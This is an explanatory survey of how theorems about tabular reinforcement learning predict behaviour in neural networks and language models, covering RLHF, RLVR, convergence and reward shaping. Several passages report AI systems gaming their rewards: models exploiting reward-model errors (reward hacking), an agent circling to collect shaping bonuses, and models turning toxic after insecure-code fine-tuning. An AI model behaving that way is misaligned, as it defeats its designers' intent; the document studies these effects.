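# How well theorems about tabular reinforcement learning have predicted the behaviour of large neural models

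## Finite decision problems, neural networks and what counts as a successful prediction

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward, a number that the designer attaches to what happens. Several of the best-known theorems in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their designers want, concern agents of this kind. Some give conditions under which training finds the best behaviour. Others concern what goes wrong when the reward doesn't fully match what the designer wants, or why an agent might avoid shutdown.

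Most of the proofs deal with small decision problems, in which the agent's behaviour fits into a table with one entry for each situation and action. Researchers now apply the results to large neural networks, especially language models, whose behaviour nobody could write out in a table. A proof guarantees its result only under its own conditions, so researchers need experiments to find out whether the same thing happens in a network. The theorems' predictions have had mixed success in these experiments.

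### A decision problem with two states

The standard model of sequential choice is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a rule for choosing the starting state, a reward for each state-action pair, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. An MDP is called finite if it has finitely many states and actions.

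Suppose an agent starts in room A or room B with equal probability, and at each step can stay or switch rooms. Staying in A earns a reward of 1, staying in B earns 3, and switching earns 0. The discount factor γ is 0.5, so a reward loses half its value with each step of delay.

A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same state, and this problem has four such policies. One of them switches in A and stays in B. The return of a run is its discounted total of rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. Under this policy, a run that begins in B has a return of 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 6, and a run that begins in A has a return of 0 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 3. The expected return is the average of the two, 4.5. No other policy has a higher expected return, so this one is optimal.

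Another way to reach 4.5 is to use the policy's occupancy measure, usually written η. For each state-action pair, η is the sum over all steps of the probability that the agent is in that state taking that action, discounted by γ per step. Under the policy just described, half the runs start in A and switch out on the first step, so the pair (A, switch) has an occupancy of 0.5. The pair (B, stay) gets 1 from the runs that begin in B and 0.5 from those that arrive a step late, for a total of 1.5. Expected return is the dot product of occupancy and reward, meaning each pair's occupancy times its reward, added up, which here gives 0.5 × 0 + 1.5 × 3 = 4.5.

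| Policy | A, stay | A, switch | B, stay | B, switch | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A, stay in B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Stay in A, switch in B | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Switch in A, stay in B | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Switch in A, switch in B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Toss a coin in both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |

In every column, the coin-tossing policy is exactly halfway between "always stay" and "always switch", and its return of 2 is halfway between 4 and 0. More generally, the occupancies of all possible policies form a convex polytope, a flat-sided solid without dents, whose corners are the occupancies of deterministic policies. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a proof. It takes any randomised policy's occupancy measure and subtracts a multiple of the occupancy of a deterministic policy that uses only actions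 already in use. The multiple is as large as possible without making any entry negative. The remainder, once rescaled, is the occupancy measure of a policy that randomises in fewer places. Repeating this step eventually expresses the original occupancy measure as a weighted average of those of deterministic policies.

The polytope has |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. In the example, it is a two-dimensional figure with four sides. The four occupancies cannot vary freely because the discounted flow into each room has to match the flow out.

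Return is a linear function on this shape, so it reaches its maximum at a corner, which means some deterministic policy is always optimal. Return is linear in occupancies but generally not in action probabilities. For example, an agent that tosses a coin in A to decide whether to stay or switch, and always stays in B, has a return of about 4.33, while the two deterministic policies it mixes have an average return of 4.25. The returns differ because when the coin comes up "stay", the agent gets another chance to switch on the next step.

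### What changes when a network replaces the table

A tabular agent keeps a separate entry for every state or state-action pair, so it can change one entry without affecting the others. A neural network computes its choices from parameters shared across states (function approximation), so an update for one state also changes the output for others.

Networks can learn in large problems only because of this sharing. *On the Limits of Tabular Hardness Metrics for Deep RL* (Conserva, Sasso and Rauber, 2025) points out that the value of one entry in a table gives no direct information about another, so a tabular learner has to visit a substantial part of the problem. A network that learns to dodge a car in one lane of the Atari game Freeway can use what it learned in every lane. The paper also connects the two regimes through a simple case in which the value of a state-action pair is a weighted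 sum of d features. The model is a table if each pair has its own feature, active only for that pair, and some transfer between pairs becomes possible when there are fewer features than pairs.

The same sharing also causes churn, which *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) defines as the unexpected change in a network's outputs for states outside the batch it has just trained on. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, measured churn in agents that learn to play Atari games by estimating the value of each action. In a typical run, one gradient update changed the agent's preferred action in about 10% of states. Schaul and colleagues had asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates a change of that size would take, and the median guess was 1,000. They also moved step by step from a table to a deep network on a toy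 game small enough to solve exactly. Of the factors they varied, the presence of function approximation was most closely associated with churn.

In a more troubling example from 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on code with security holes, an experiment that *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) takes as its starting point. The models wrote insecure code, as expected, but they also gave toxic answers to general questions unrelated to programming. Fine-tuning on secure code, or on insecure code with an educational framing, had no such effect. In a table, changing the entries for programming requests would not have changed the entries for other questions. The effect appears across model families, even when fine-tuning adjusts only a tiny add-on to the model's weights, but researchers still disagree about why it spreads so far, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026).

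A network's fixed architecture may also prevent it from expressing some policies. The policies it can express fill a region of the polytope that may not include the best corner. Language models have a well-known limit of this type. A model condenses the text so far into D numbers, then turns these into one score for each of the V tokens (words or word fragments) in its vocabulary, where V is usually far larger than D. The table of scores for all contexts therefore has rank at most D, so the model cannot reproduce every set of next-token probabilities.

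This limit matters less than it seems to. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, prove that a model with D as low as 2 can still give the most likely next token its correct probability, to any precision. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) finds that a table of the permitted rank could fit the next-token frequencies in real text far better than the largest trained models do.

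Training seems to be the tighter constraint. Godey and Artzi found that the output layer discards 95 to 99% of the size of the learning signal on its way back to the rest of the network. They then invented a trivial language in which every sequence repeats a single symbol. A transformer can express this language perfectly, but with D at 576 and a vocabulary of 131,072 symbols, their model failed to learn it at any learning rate they tried. A network's ability to represent a good policy therefore does not guarantee that training will find one, and the convergence theorems concern whether it does.

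In a finite MDP, any theorem that holds for every policy also holds for policies represented by networks. Each such policy has an occupancy measure in the polytope, and its return is the dot product of that measure and the reward. Theorems about learning rules that change one table entry at a time don't automatically extend to networks.

### Language models as decision problems

*CPGD* (2025) describes two standard ways to treat language model fine-tuning as an MDP. In the response-level version, the state is the prompt, the action is the entire response, and the episode ends after that one action. This one-step problem is called a contextual bandit. The occupancy of a prompt-response pair is the frequency of the prompt times the probability of the response, so in this version expected reward is linear in the model's response probabilities.

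In the token-level version, the state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the action is the next token. The transition is deterministic because it only appends the chosen token to the text. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) noted that common practice mixes the token-level and whole-response versions. Developers learn a reward for whole responses and assign it at the last token, while the training algorithm estimates values and makes updates token by token. The total reward of a response is the same under either description, but the descriptions differ in how the algorithm can divide credit among the tokens.

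Both problems are finite. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) defines the state space as all token strings up to a maximum length, and *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) counts V^L possible responses of length L, where V is the vocabulary size. With a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, which is small by current standards, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹ possible responses of 100 tokens. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) put a large engineering effort into writing out 155 common game and grid benchmarks as complete tables, which ran to tens of millions of states.

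When a theorem fails to apply to a language model, the cause is usually an assumption other than finiteness, such as a separate table entry for each state or repeated visits to every state. *DPO Meets PPO* (2024) shows that a learner that receives only a score for each whole response, and cannot generalise from one response to another, has to try every response to be sure of finding the best. Actual training samples only a tiny fraction of the possible responses, and it works because the network generalises between them, which the tabular model leaves out.

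### RLHF, the KL penalty and RLVR

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made these questions practical. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) breaks the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human judgements about which of two responses is better and train a second network, the reward model, to predict them. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to make the language model produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The reward model's score is a proxy reward, and what the designers actually want is the true reward.

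The usual link between scores and judgements is the Bradley-Terry model. If the reward model gives responses y₁ and y₂ to prompt x the scores r(x, y₁) and r(x, y₂), the probability that a person prefers y₁ is

exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)].

The chance that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between the two scores. A lead of 1 point corresponds to a 73% chance and a lead of 2 points to 88%. *Equilibrate RLHF* (2025) describes training as adjusting the reward model to make the recorded human choices as probable as possible under this formula. The reward model is itself a network, so it extrapolates when it scores responses unlike any that people compared.

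Optimising those scores without restraint can make responses worse, because the language model comes to exploit the reward model's errors. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) gives this as the reason for the KL penalty. Developers keep a copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, the reference policy, and maximise

expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference).

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under the new model and its probability under the reference policy, averaged over the new model's responses. A model that always gives one response, to which the reference policy assigned a probability of 1%, has a divergence of ln 100, or about 4.6. With β at 0.1, its reward would have to rise by 0.46 points to offset the penalty. The penalty also makes the objective nonlinear in the occupancy measure, so the argument that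 some deterministic policy must be optimal no longer applies.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks the response, for instance by comparing an answer with the known solution or by running software tests. The result of the check is the reward. Lambert describes RLVR as the newest part of post-training, the work done on a model after its initial training on text, alongside supervised fine-tuning and preference training. RLVR removes the errors that come from a learned reward model, but the check is still a proxy, since code can pass a set of tests without doing what its user needed.

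### From a theorem to a prediction

When a theorem's premise is false, the theorem does not establish its conclusion, even if the conclusion is true. People still use theorems to make predictions in these cases, and some of those predictions deserve more trust than others.

It is safest to apply a theorem directly to a system after checking that its premises hold there. The dot-product formula for return, for example, applies to any network policy in a finite MDP. More often a premise is only nearly true, and the prediction assumes that the mechanism in the proof still works. Karwowski and colleagues, for instance, analyse an idealised process that moves through the polytope in the direction of fastest improvement, and they expect most training algorithms to follow a path that "roughly approximates steepest ascent". That expectation is reasonable, but it is an additional claim about training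 algorithms and needs its own evidence.

Analogy is weaker, because the theorem and the system share a vocabulary, and perhaps an intuitive picture, but nobody has shown that the same mechanism operates in both. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves its results for optimal policies and leaves extending them to learned policies for future work. Anyone who applies those results to a trained network without first extending them is arguing by analogy.

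To judge a theorem's prediction, one has to ask separately whether the theorem's premises hold for the network, whether the predicted behaviour appeared, and whether it appeared for the reason the proof gives. The answers lead to one of four verdicts. A prediction *held* if the behaviour appeared and experiments trace it to the mechanism in the proof, even if some premises were not exactly true. It *held for a different reason* if something else produced the behaviour. It *failed* if researchers looked for the behaviour where it was predicted and did not find it. It was *not tested* if nobody has run an experiment that could have settled the matter, which includes cases where the behaviour appeared but nobody has isolated its cause. A theorem whose prediction failed is still true of the problems it was about.

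The reasons behind a correct forecast matter because a forecast that came true by luck gives no guidance once conditions change. A correct forecast is also weak evidence for a theorem if the behaviour was likely anyway. If the behaviour had a 90% chance of appearing whether or not the theorem's mechanism was at work, seeing it should not change anyone's confidence in that mechanism.

An agent that always takes the action it currently rates highest should see very little of a nearly deterministic Atari game, so designers make it act at random a small fraction of the time, often 1%. Agents with this setting explore well enough to learn, as predicted. But when Schaul and colleagues removed the random actions after a brief initial phase, the agents still learned well in many games. The network's preferred actions were changing so fast, an effect called churn, that the agents explored anyway.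 In another variant, the agents kept the random actions but chose moves with an older, rarely refreshed copy of the network, which removed most of the churn, and performance sometimes fell. When both sources of variety were removed, performance collapsed in most games. The original observation fitted the textbook account, and only the experiments that removed one cause at a time showed how little the random actions contributed to exploration.

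Numerical agreement can mislead in the same way. Laidlaw and colleagues used their 155 tables to compute how many steps an agent needs to find an optimal policy according to several theoretical bounds, and compared the results with the number PPO, a widely used training algorithm, took. One bound was typically within a factor of 20 of the truth, closer than any of the others, but its rank correlation with PPO's results was only 0.26, so it was little use for distinguishing easy games from hard ones. It was derived for agents that explore systematically, whereas PPO explores at random. Laidlaw and colleagues' own measure, the effective horizon, is roughly the number of steps an agent must plan ahead before random play suffices to compare its options. Estimates based on it were typically off by a factor of 31, but their correlation with PPO's results was 0.81, so they better predicted which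 problems PPO would find difficult.

Even that success has limits, because the effective horizon does not account for generalisation. Conserva and colleagues combined it with two older tabular measures of difficulty to try to predict how much reward agents with neural networks would forgo while learning. Some agents saw images and others saw a list of numbers describing the state. Across four families of games, the combined model explained 9% of the variation. It explained 30% when fitted to the image-based agents alone and 60% when fitted to the others. For frozen lake, a grid game with fewer than 100 states, it explained 96%. Part of that rise comes from fitting each family separately, which gives the model more freedom, and another small grid game reached only 42%, so a small state space does not guarantee that tabular theory will work. The tabular measures depend only on the underlying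 decision problem, which was identical for both kinds of agent, so they could not capture how the form of the input affected the network.

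## Convergence theorems: does training reach the optimal policy?

Several alignment theorems, including the first results on power-seeking, describe optimal policies. They apply directly to a trained network only if it has learned an optimal policy. Convergence theorems give conditions under which a learning rule reaches one. The best-known cover Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, and policy gradient methods, which adjust the action probabilities.

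### Q-learning, from tables to networks

Q-learning keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for every state-action pair. It stands for the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on. After each step, the agent moves the entry for the pair it has just tried part of the way towards a target,

r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

which is the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best-looking action in the next state, s′.

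Young and Sutton (2020), in *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification*, cite proofs from 1994 that the table converges to the correct values if the agent tries every state-action pair infinitely often and its step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. The step sizes must have an infinite sum, so that an estimate can move any distance, but their squares must have a finite sum, so that random noise averages out. A step size of 1/n on the nth visit to a pair meets both conditions.

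The proof works because the target multiplies the next state's value by γ, which shrinks any error in that value. In the problem with two rooms, the correct value of staying in B is 6, so a table of zeros has a largest error of 6. If the agent repeatedly replaces every entry with its exact target, the largest error halves each time, to 3 and then to 1.5, because γ is 0.5.

With a network, correcting one value also changes others, including those used to compute the targets. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) gives a small example from the 1990s. Two states have estimated values w and 2w, where w is a single shared parameter. All rewards are zero, so w should be 0. The first state leads to the second, and the agent repeatedly updates only the first. The target is 2γw, so each update changes w in proportion to (2γ − 1)w. If γ is above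 0.5, w grows forever.

This failure occurs only when training combines function approximation, bootstrapping (using one estimate as the target for another) and off-policy learning (training on a different mix of states from the one the current policy visits). Sutton and Barto's textbook calls this combination the deadly triad. DQN, the deep version of Q-learning that first learned to play many Atari games, uses all three.

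Van Hasselt and colleagues trained 336 variants of DQN on 57 Atari games, three times each, to see how often the triad causes trouble in practice. Rewards lay between −1 and 1 and γ was 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100. No run's value estimates grew without limit, but they passed 100 at some point in 61% of the runs that used plain Q-learning. They often climbed above a million and then came back down. Runs with unrealistic estimates tended to play worse.

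The experiment also varied each part of the triad. With plain Q-learning, 94% of runs passed 100 with one-step targets, and 21% did with ten-step targets, which rely less on bootstrapping. Making the training data more off-policy raised the share of runs passing 100 from 52% to 77%. Both results match the theory, though the instability was milder than in the textbook examples. The team had also expected larger networks to behave more like tables and be more stable, but the share was 53% for small networks and 67% for larger ones.

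Stable learning can still end at a bad policy. In an example by Young and Sutton, an agent chooses once between a left path worth 0 and a right path worth 2. The first state on each path shares its estimated value with the second state on the other path. When the agent goes left, it learns that the second state on that path is worth −1, so the first state on the right path also looks worth −1, against 0 for the left. When it goes right, it learns that the second state on that path is worth 3, so the first state on the left path also looks worth 3, against 2 for the right. Left looks better in both cases, so the agent settles permanently on the left path, although its shared values could have represented the better policy.

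### Policy gradients can be very slow

A tabular policy gradient method stores a number θ(s, a) for each pair and turns the numbers for each state into probabilities with the softmax function:

π(a|s) = exp θ(s, a) / Σ exp θ(s, a′).

Training then repeatedly adjusts the θs in the direction that raises expected return fastest. PPO and most other algorithms for fine-tuning language models with reinforcement learning belong to this family.

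Gradient ascent can get stuck at a point that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal et al., 2019) proved that the tabular softmax method avoids this and approaches the global optimum. The theorem assumes exact gradients and a nonzero chance of starting in each state. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao et al., 2020) then proved that the gap to the optimum shrinks in proportion to 1/t after t steps, and can't shrink faster in the long run. In a problem with one state, the gap is at most 1/(c²t), where c is the lowest probability the policy gives the best action during training, so the guarantee is of little practical use when c is tiny.

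Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, a right one with a reward of 1 and a wrong one with a reward of 0. The right one has probability p, and training adjusts its log-odds, ln[p/(1 − p)]. Expected reward is p, and its gradient with respect to the log-odds is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when p is 0.5, but about 0.0001 when p is 0.0001. Supervised training on the right response maximises ln p, whose gradient is 1 − p, which is close to 1 when p is small. The table gives the number of steps each method needs to bring p up to 0.5 with a step size of 1.

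| Starting p | Policy gradient | Supervised training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 110 | 6 |
| 0.0001 | about 10,000 | 10 |
| 0.000001 | about 1,000,000 | 15 |

With more than two actions, the policy may also move towards a suboptimal action first. Mei and colleagues gave three actions rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1. When the starting probabilities were 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, the policy was close to optimal after 100 steps. When they swapped the first two probabilities, the policy moved towards the second-best action and took more than 7,000 steps to move away from it.

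Convergence can be far slower on long tasks. In *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2021) constructed problems in which the number of steps needed to converge is doubly exponential in 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly how far ahead the agent has to look. This happens even with exact gradients and a favourable start.

When states or actions share parameters, even eventual convergence to the optimal policy is no longer guaranteed. *Ordering-based Conditions for Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) notes that the training objective for a softmax policy built on fixed features can have exponentially many suboptimal local maxima in the worst case, so any general guarantee needs extra assumptions about the features.

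### Why deep reinforcement learning often works anyway

Worst-case theory suggests that an agent exploring at random may have to try almost every sequence of actions. For the first 50 steps of Freeway, that would take about 10²⁵ steps of experience. PPO and DQN each found an optimal policy in under 1.5 million steps.

Laidlaw and colleagues looked for the reason in their 155 exact tables, which cover 67 Atari games, 55 levels from the Procgen benchmark and 33 MiniGrid mazes. All were deterministic, with lengths of 10 to 200 steps, and some were cut short to keep the tables manageable. Within five million steps, PPO found an optimal policy in 95 of the 155 and DQN in 117.

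In about two thirds of the games, an agent can act optimally by always choosing the action that would have the highest expected return if every later action were random. Surprisingly, this property best separated success from failure. PPO solved 80 of the 104 games with the property and only 15 of the 51 without it.

The two-room problem lacks the property. From A, staying and then acting at random has an expected return of 1.75, while switching and then acting at random has 1.25, so the agent would stay even though switching is optimal. If the agent instead compares all pairs of actions before the random play begins, the best pair that starts with switching has an expected return of 2.125 and the best that starts with staying has 1.875, so the agent correctly switches.

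The effective horizon generalises this idea. It equals k + log_A m, where k is the number of steps the agent plans ahead, m is the number of random continuations it needs to compare the plans reliably, and A is the number of actions at each step. The value of k is chosen to make the total as small as possible. The amount of experience needed to learn grows exponentially with the effective horizon instead of with the full length of the game.

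Estimates based on the effective horizon predicted DQN's results nearly as well as PPO's, with rank correlations of 0.74 and 0.81. The worst-case bound's correlations were only 0.15 for DQN and 0.24 for PPO. For comparison, the correlation between PPO's and DQN's results was 0.77. Laidlaw and colleagues also wrote a simple algorithm that plans only a few steps and then samples random play. It needed fewer steps than DQN in more than half the games, which is evidence that the proposed mechanism can account for much of the algorithms' performance.

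The worst-case theorems were correct, but most of these games were much easier than the worst case, so the forecast that random exploration would be hopeless was wrong for them. Forecasts based on the effective horizon were accurate, at least for deterministic games. PPO still failed to find an optimal policy in 60 of the 155 games, so training does not reliably reach the optimum even in short games where the optimum is known.

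### Language models stall when rewards barely vary

In the example with two responses, p(1 − p) is also the variance of the reward. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) extends this link to real language models. It proves that the size of the gradient for a prompt is at most a constant times the standard deviation of the reward raised to the power 2/3. The constant depends on the length of the response and on how sensitive the network's outputs are to its parameters. The result covers any differentiable network that produces tokens through a softmax, so the policy doesn't have to be tabular.

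A model has very little to learn from if almost everything it is likely to write earns the same poor reward. Razin, Zhou and colleagues tested this with GPT-2 and T5, two older language models, on seven text-generation datasets. Three of the datasets contained many prompts with almost no variation in reward and a low average reward. On NarrativeQA, which asks questions about stories, the correlation between a prompt's initial reward variation and the change in its reward was 0.48 for reinforcement learning and 0.05 for supervised training.

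Poor exploration could produce the same pattern, since a model that samples only a few responses may miss the good ones. To rule this out, the team built classification tasks with so few possible answers that they could compute the exact gradient. They first trained each network to spread its probability over several labels per example, then rewarded a single label. Reinforcement learning made almost no progress when that label was outside the original set, as predicted and for the reason the proof gives. Supervised training quickly reached the maximum reward in the same cases.

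A tabular result about entropy was a worse predictor in the same study. Mei and colleagues had proved that a bonus for keeping the policy random makes convergence exponentially fast in a table, though to a slightly different optimum. On NarrativeQA, ordinary reinforcement learning reached an average training reward of 0.101, and entropy bonuses of three different strengths lowered it to 0.080, 0.024 and 0.011. A language model can give a vast number of useless responses, so making it more random mostly doesn't help it find the good ones.

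Supervised training beforehand raised the reward to 0.537. With only 1% of the labelled examples and 40% of the usual steps, the model still reached 96% of the reward it reached after the full supervised phase.

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to RLHF. They proved that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the reward variance to the power −1/3. They also proved that, for tabular policies, training can be arbitrarily slow with a reward model that ranks every pair of responses correctly, and fast with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. The accurate model might give nearly identical scores to all the likely responses, while the inaccurate one might give a very high score to just one good response.

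The experiments used the language model Pythia-2.8B and six reward models, with a separate high-quality reward model standing in for the true reward. After one pass through the training prompts, initial reward variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the increase in the proxy reward and 0.83 with the increase in the true reward. One of the six reward models ranked responses perfectly but gave them similar scores, and the language model improved more slowly with it than with less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes, training on some proxies raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. With longer training, the proxies lost this advantage, and the true reward levelled off or fell.

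Six reward models are a small sample, and the researchers built one of them specifically to have low variance. Even so, the results in a real language model matched the tabular prediction that accuracy alone doesn't make a reward model effective for training. Low variance slowed training, as it does in the proofs.

### Whether RLVR can go beyond the base model

RLVR usually gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the reward variance is again p(1 − p). In practice, training also has to estimate gradients from samples. If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of solving a problem and tries it eight times, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is about 0.08%. When all eight fail, their rewards are identical, and an algorithm that learns by comparing them gets no signal from that problem.

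RLVR may teach a model to solve new problems, or it may make the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by comparing RLVR-trained models with the base models they started from on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. It used pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

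The RLVR models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts, k, rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. During one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. When the researchers read the base models' solutions to the hardest problems those models solved, most of the problems had at least one attempt with valid reasoning, so lucky guesses did not explain the results.

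The tabular theorem doesn't predict this loss of coverage, because with exact gradients, small steps and a separate entry for each response, the probability of a correct answer to a training problem can only rise. The loss must come from something the theorem leaves out, such as sampling error or parameters shared between problems. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) proposes sampling as the cause. In its simplified model, the policy settles on a common wrong approach before training samples a rare correct one. The paper therefore predicts that losses will be concentrated on problems the base model rarely solves.

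In a direct reply to Yue and colleagues, *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) follows individual problems through training. Some problems that the base model failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but other problems stopped being solvable, and these losses increasingly offset the gains. A fall in average coverage can therefore hide real gains. When training used only the hardest problems, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

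This doesn't prove that the model learned something entirely new. A response with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has a 77% chance of never appearing in 256 attempts. Since a softmax gives every response some probability, whether a base model counts as able to produce a response depends on how many attempts are allowed. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examines the network's internal representations and finds that RLVR improves arithmetic by changing the final output distribution, with little change to how the model represents its reasoning errors.

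The prediction that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) mostly amplifies what the base model already does with noticeable probability has held up fairly well, but that has not been true of the stronger claim that RLVR can't make new problems solvable in practice.

### Improvement from random rewards

A model's test scores can rise after RLVR even if it learned nothing from the reward. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) gave random rewards to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model from Alibaba. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points with rewards for correct answers.

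A random reward has the same expected value for every response, so every policy is optimal and the exact gradient is zero. The convergence theorems therefore give no reason to expect improvement, and the gain must come from how the algorithm uses samples or from what the model had already learned.

Shao and colleagues point to clipping, which limits how much one update can change a response's probability. They argue that clipping favours behaviour the model already prefers, which for this model included reasoning in computer code. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues instead that the benchmark had leaked into the model's original training data. On newly generated arithmetic problems, correct rewards gave steady gains, while random rewards gave small, unstable gains or none. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, reports that the Qwen model could reconstruct 54.6% of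 MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model from Meta.

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen and colleagues (2025) dispute both accounts. They argue that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the responses are, and that their own training data was not contaminated. They attribute the gains to the strength of the starting model, since a more accurate model produces fewer wrong answers for a random reward to reinforce. Some of the reported gains may also reflect low starting scores. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores in several reinforcement learning papers, including this one, with official and standardised results and found discrepancies.

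A newer paper, *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), used two saved versions of OLMo 2, an open language model, from slightly different points in its original training. It trained each version 16 times on identical stored responses with identical random rewards. The earlier version gained 0.6 points on average and the later one 4.5, so the quality of the responses can't be the whole explanation. The problems were synthetic, so leaked answers are also an unlikely cause. But the later version's best run rose from 13.5% to 80%, which accounts for most of its average gain. Random rewards seem to have produced a few very lucky runs rather than dependable improvement.

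In the original Qwen experiment, training on correct rewards improved the model as expected, but training on rewards that contained no information improved it nearly three quarters as much. At least part of the improvement may therefore have happened for a different reason than the one behind the prediction. Why uninformative rewards helped is still in dispute, and the effect is much weaker or absent in many other models.

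### How close a trained model is to optimal

RLVR provides an unusually clear test, because a policy that was optimal for its training reward would answer every training problem correctly. After the run that Yue and colleagues followed, the model was still wrong more than half the time on its training problems. They also compared six algorithms on new problems of the same type. In every case, the trained model's pass@1 was more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256, so the trained models often failed on problems that the base model could solve at least once in 256 attempts. These were academic experiments with a model of about 7 billion parameters, and larger training runs may get closer to the optimum.

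In RLHF, developers don't aim for the highest possible reward. The KL penalty changes which policy is optimal, and Razin, Wang and colleagues note that developers commonly stop training after a few passes through the data, before reward hacking begins.

The prediction that training reaches an optimal policy therefore held for many short games and failed for the language models in these experiments. It is safer to treat a fine-tuned model as an improved version of its starting point, with the largest gains on prompts where its likely responses earned clearly different rewards. Even if a model reached the maximum reward, that would not settle whether it pursues reward, a question that is part of the dispute over the power-seeking theorems.

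## Reward shaping: which changes to a reward leave behaviour alone

Reinforcement learning stalls when almost everything an agent tries earns the same reward. A common remedy is reward shaping, which adds bonuses to guide the agent towards the goal, but the agent may learn to collect the bonuses instead of reaching the goal. Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) recount an example from 1998, in which two researchers rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles around its starting point.

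"Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations" (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) identified a type of reward bonus that never changes the optimal policy. The theorem doesn't imply that such a bonus will leave the trained agent unchanged, since training may stop far from the optimum.

### A bonus that cancels out

The designer first gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, usually as a rough guess of how promising the state is. Each time the agent moves from s to s′, it receives an extra reward of

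F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The theorem states that a finite MDP has the same optimal policies with or without this bonus, however bad the guesses are. To see why, add up the discounted bonuses over a run of T steps:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. If the run never ends and γ is below 1, the final term shrinks to zero as the run gets longer. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends only on the starting state. Shaping therefore changes the return of every policy by the same amount, so near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal.

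*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba, 2026) checks the theorem on a three-state problem. The agent can move forward from the start to a middle state and then to the end, where it receives a reward of 1. In either of the first two states, it can instead choose an action that gives a reward of −0.1 and puts it at the start. The discount factor is 0.9. A designer who badly misjudged the problem might give the start a potential of 10 and the other states 0.

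| Policy | Original return | Return with shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Forward, then forward | 0.90 | −9.10 |
| Forward, then back to the start | −0.47 | −10.47 |
| Stay at the start | −1.00 | −11.00 |

Every return falls by 10, so going forward twice is still the best policy. Hounwanou and colleagues tried four potentials of their own, including one with values 10 to 20 times the size of the rewards, and the optimal policy was the same each time. But the first step forward now gives a reward of −10, while staying at the start gives −1.1 per step. An agent that has not yet found the reward at the end therefore has good reason to stay where it is.

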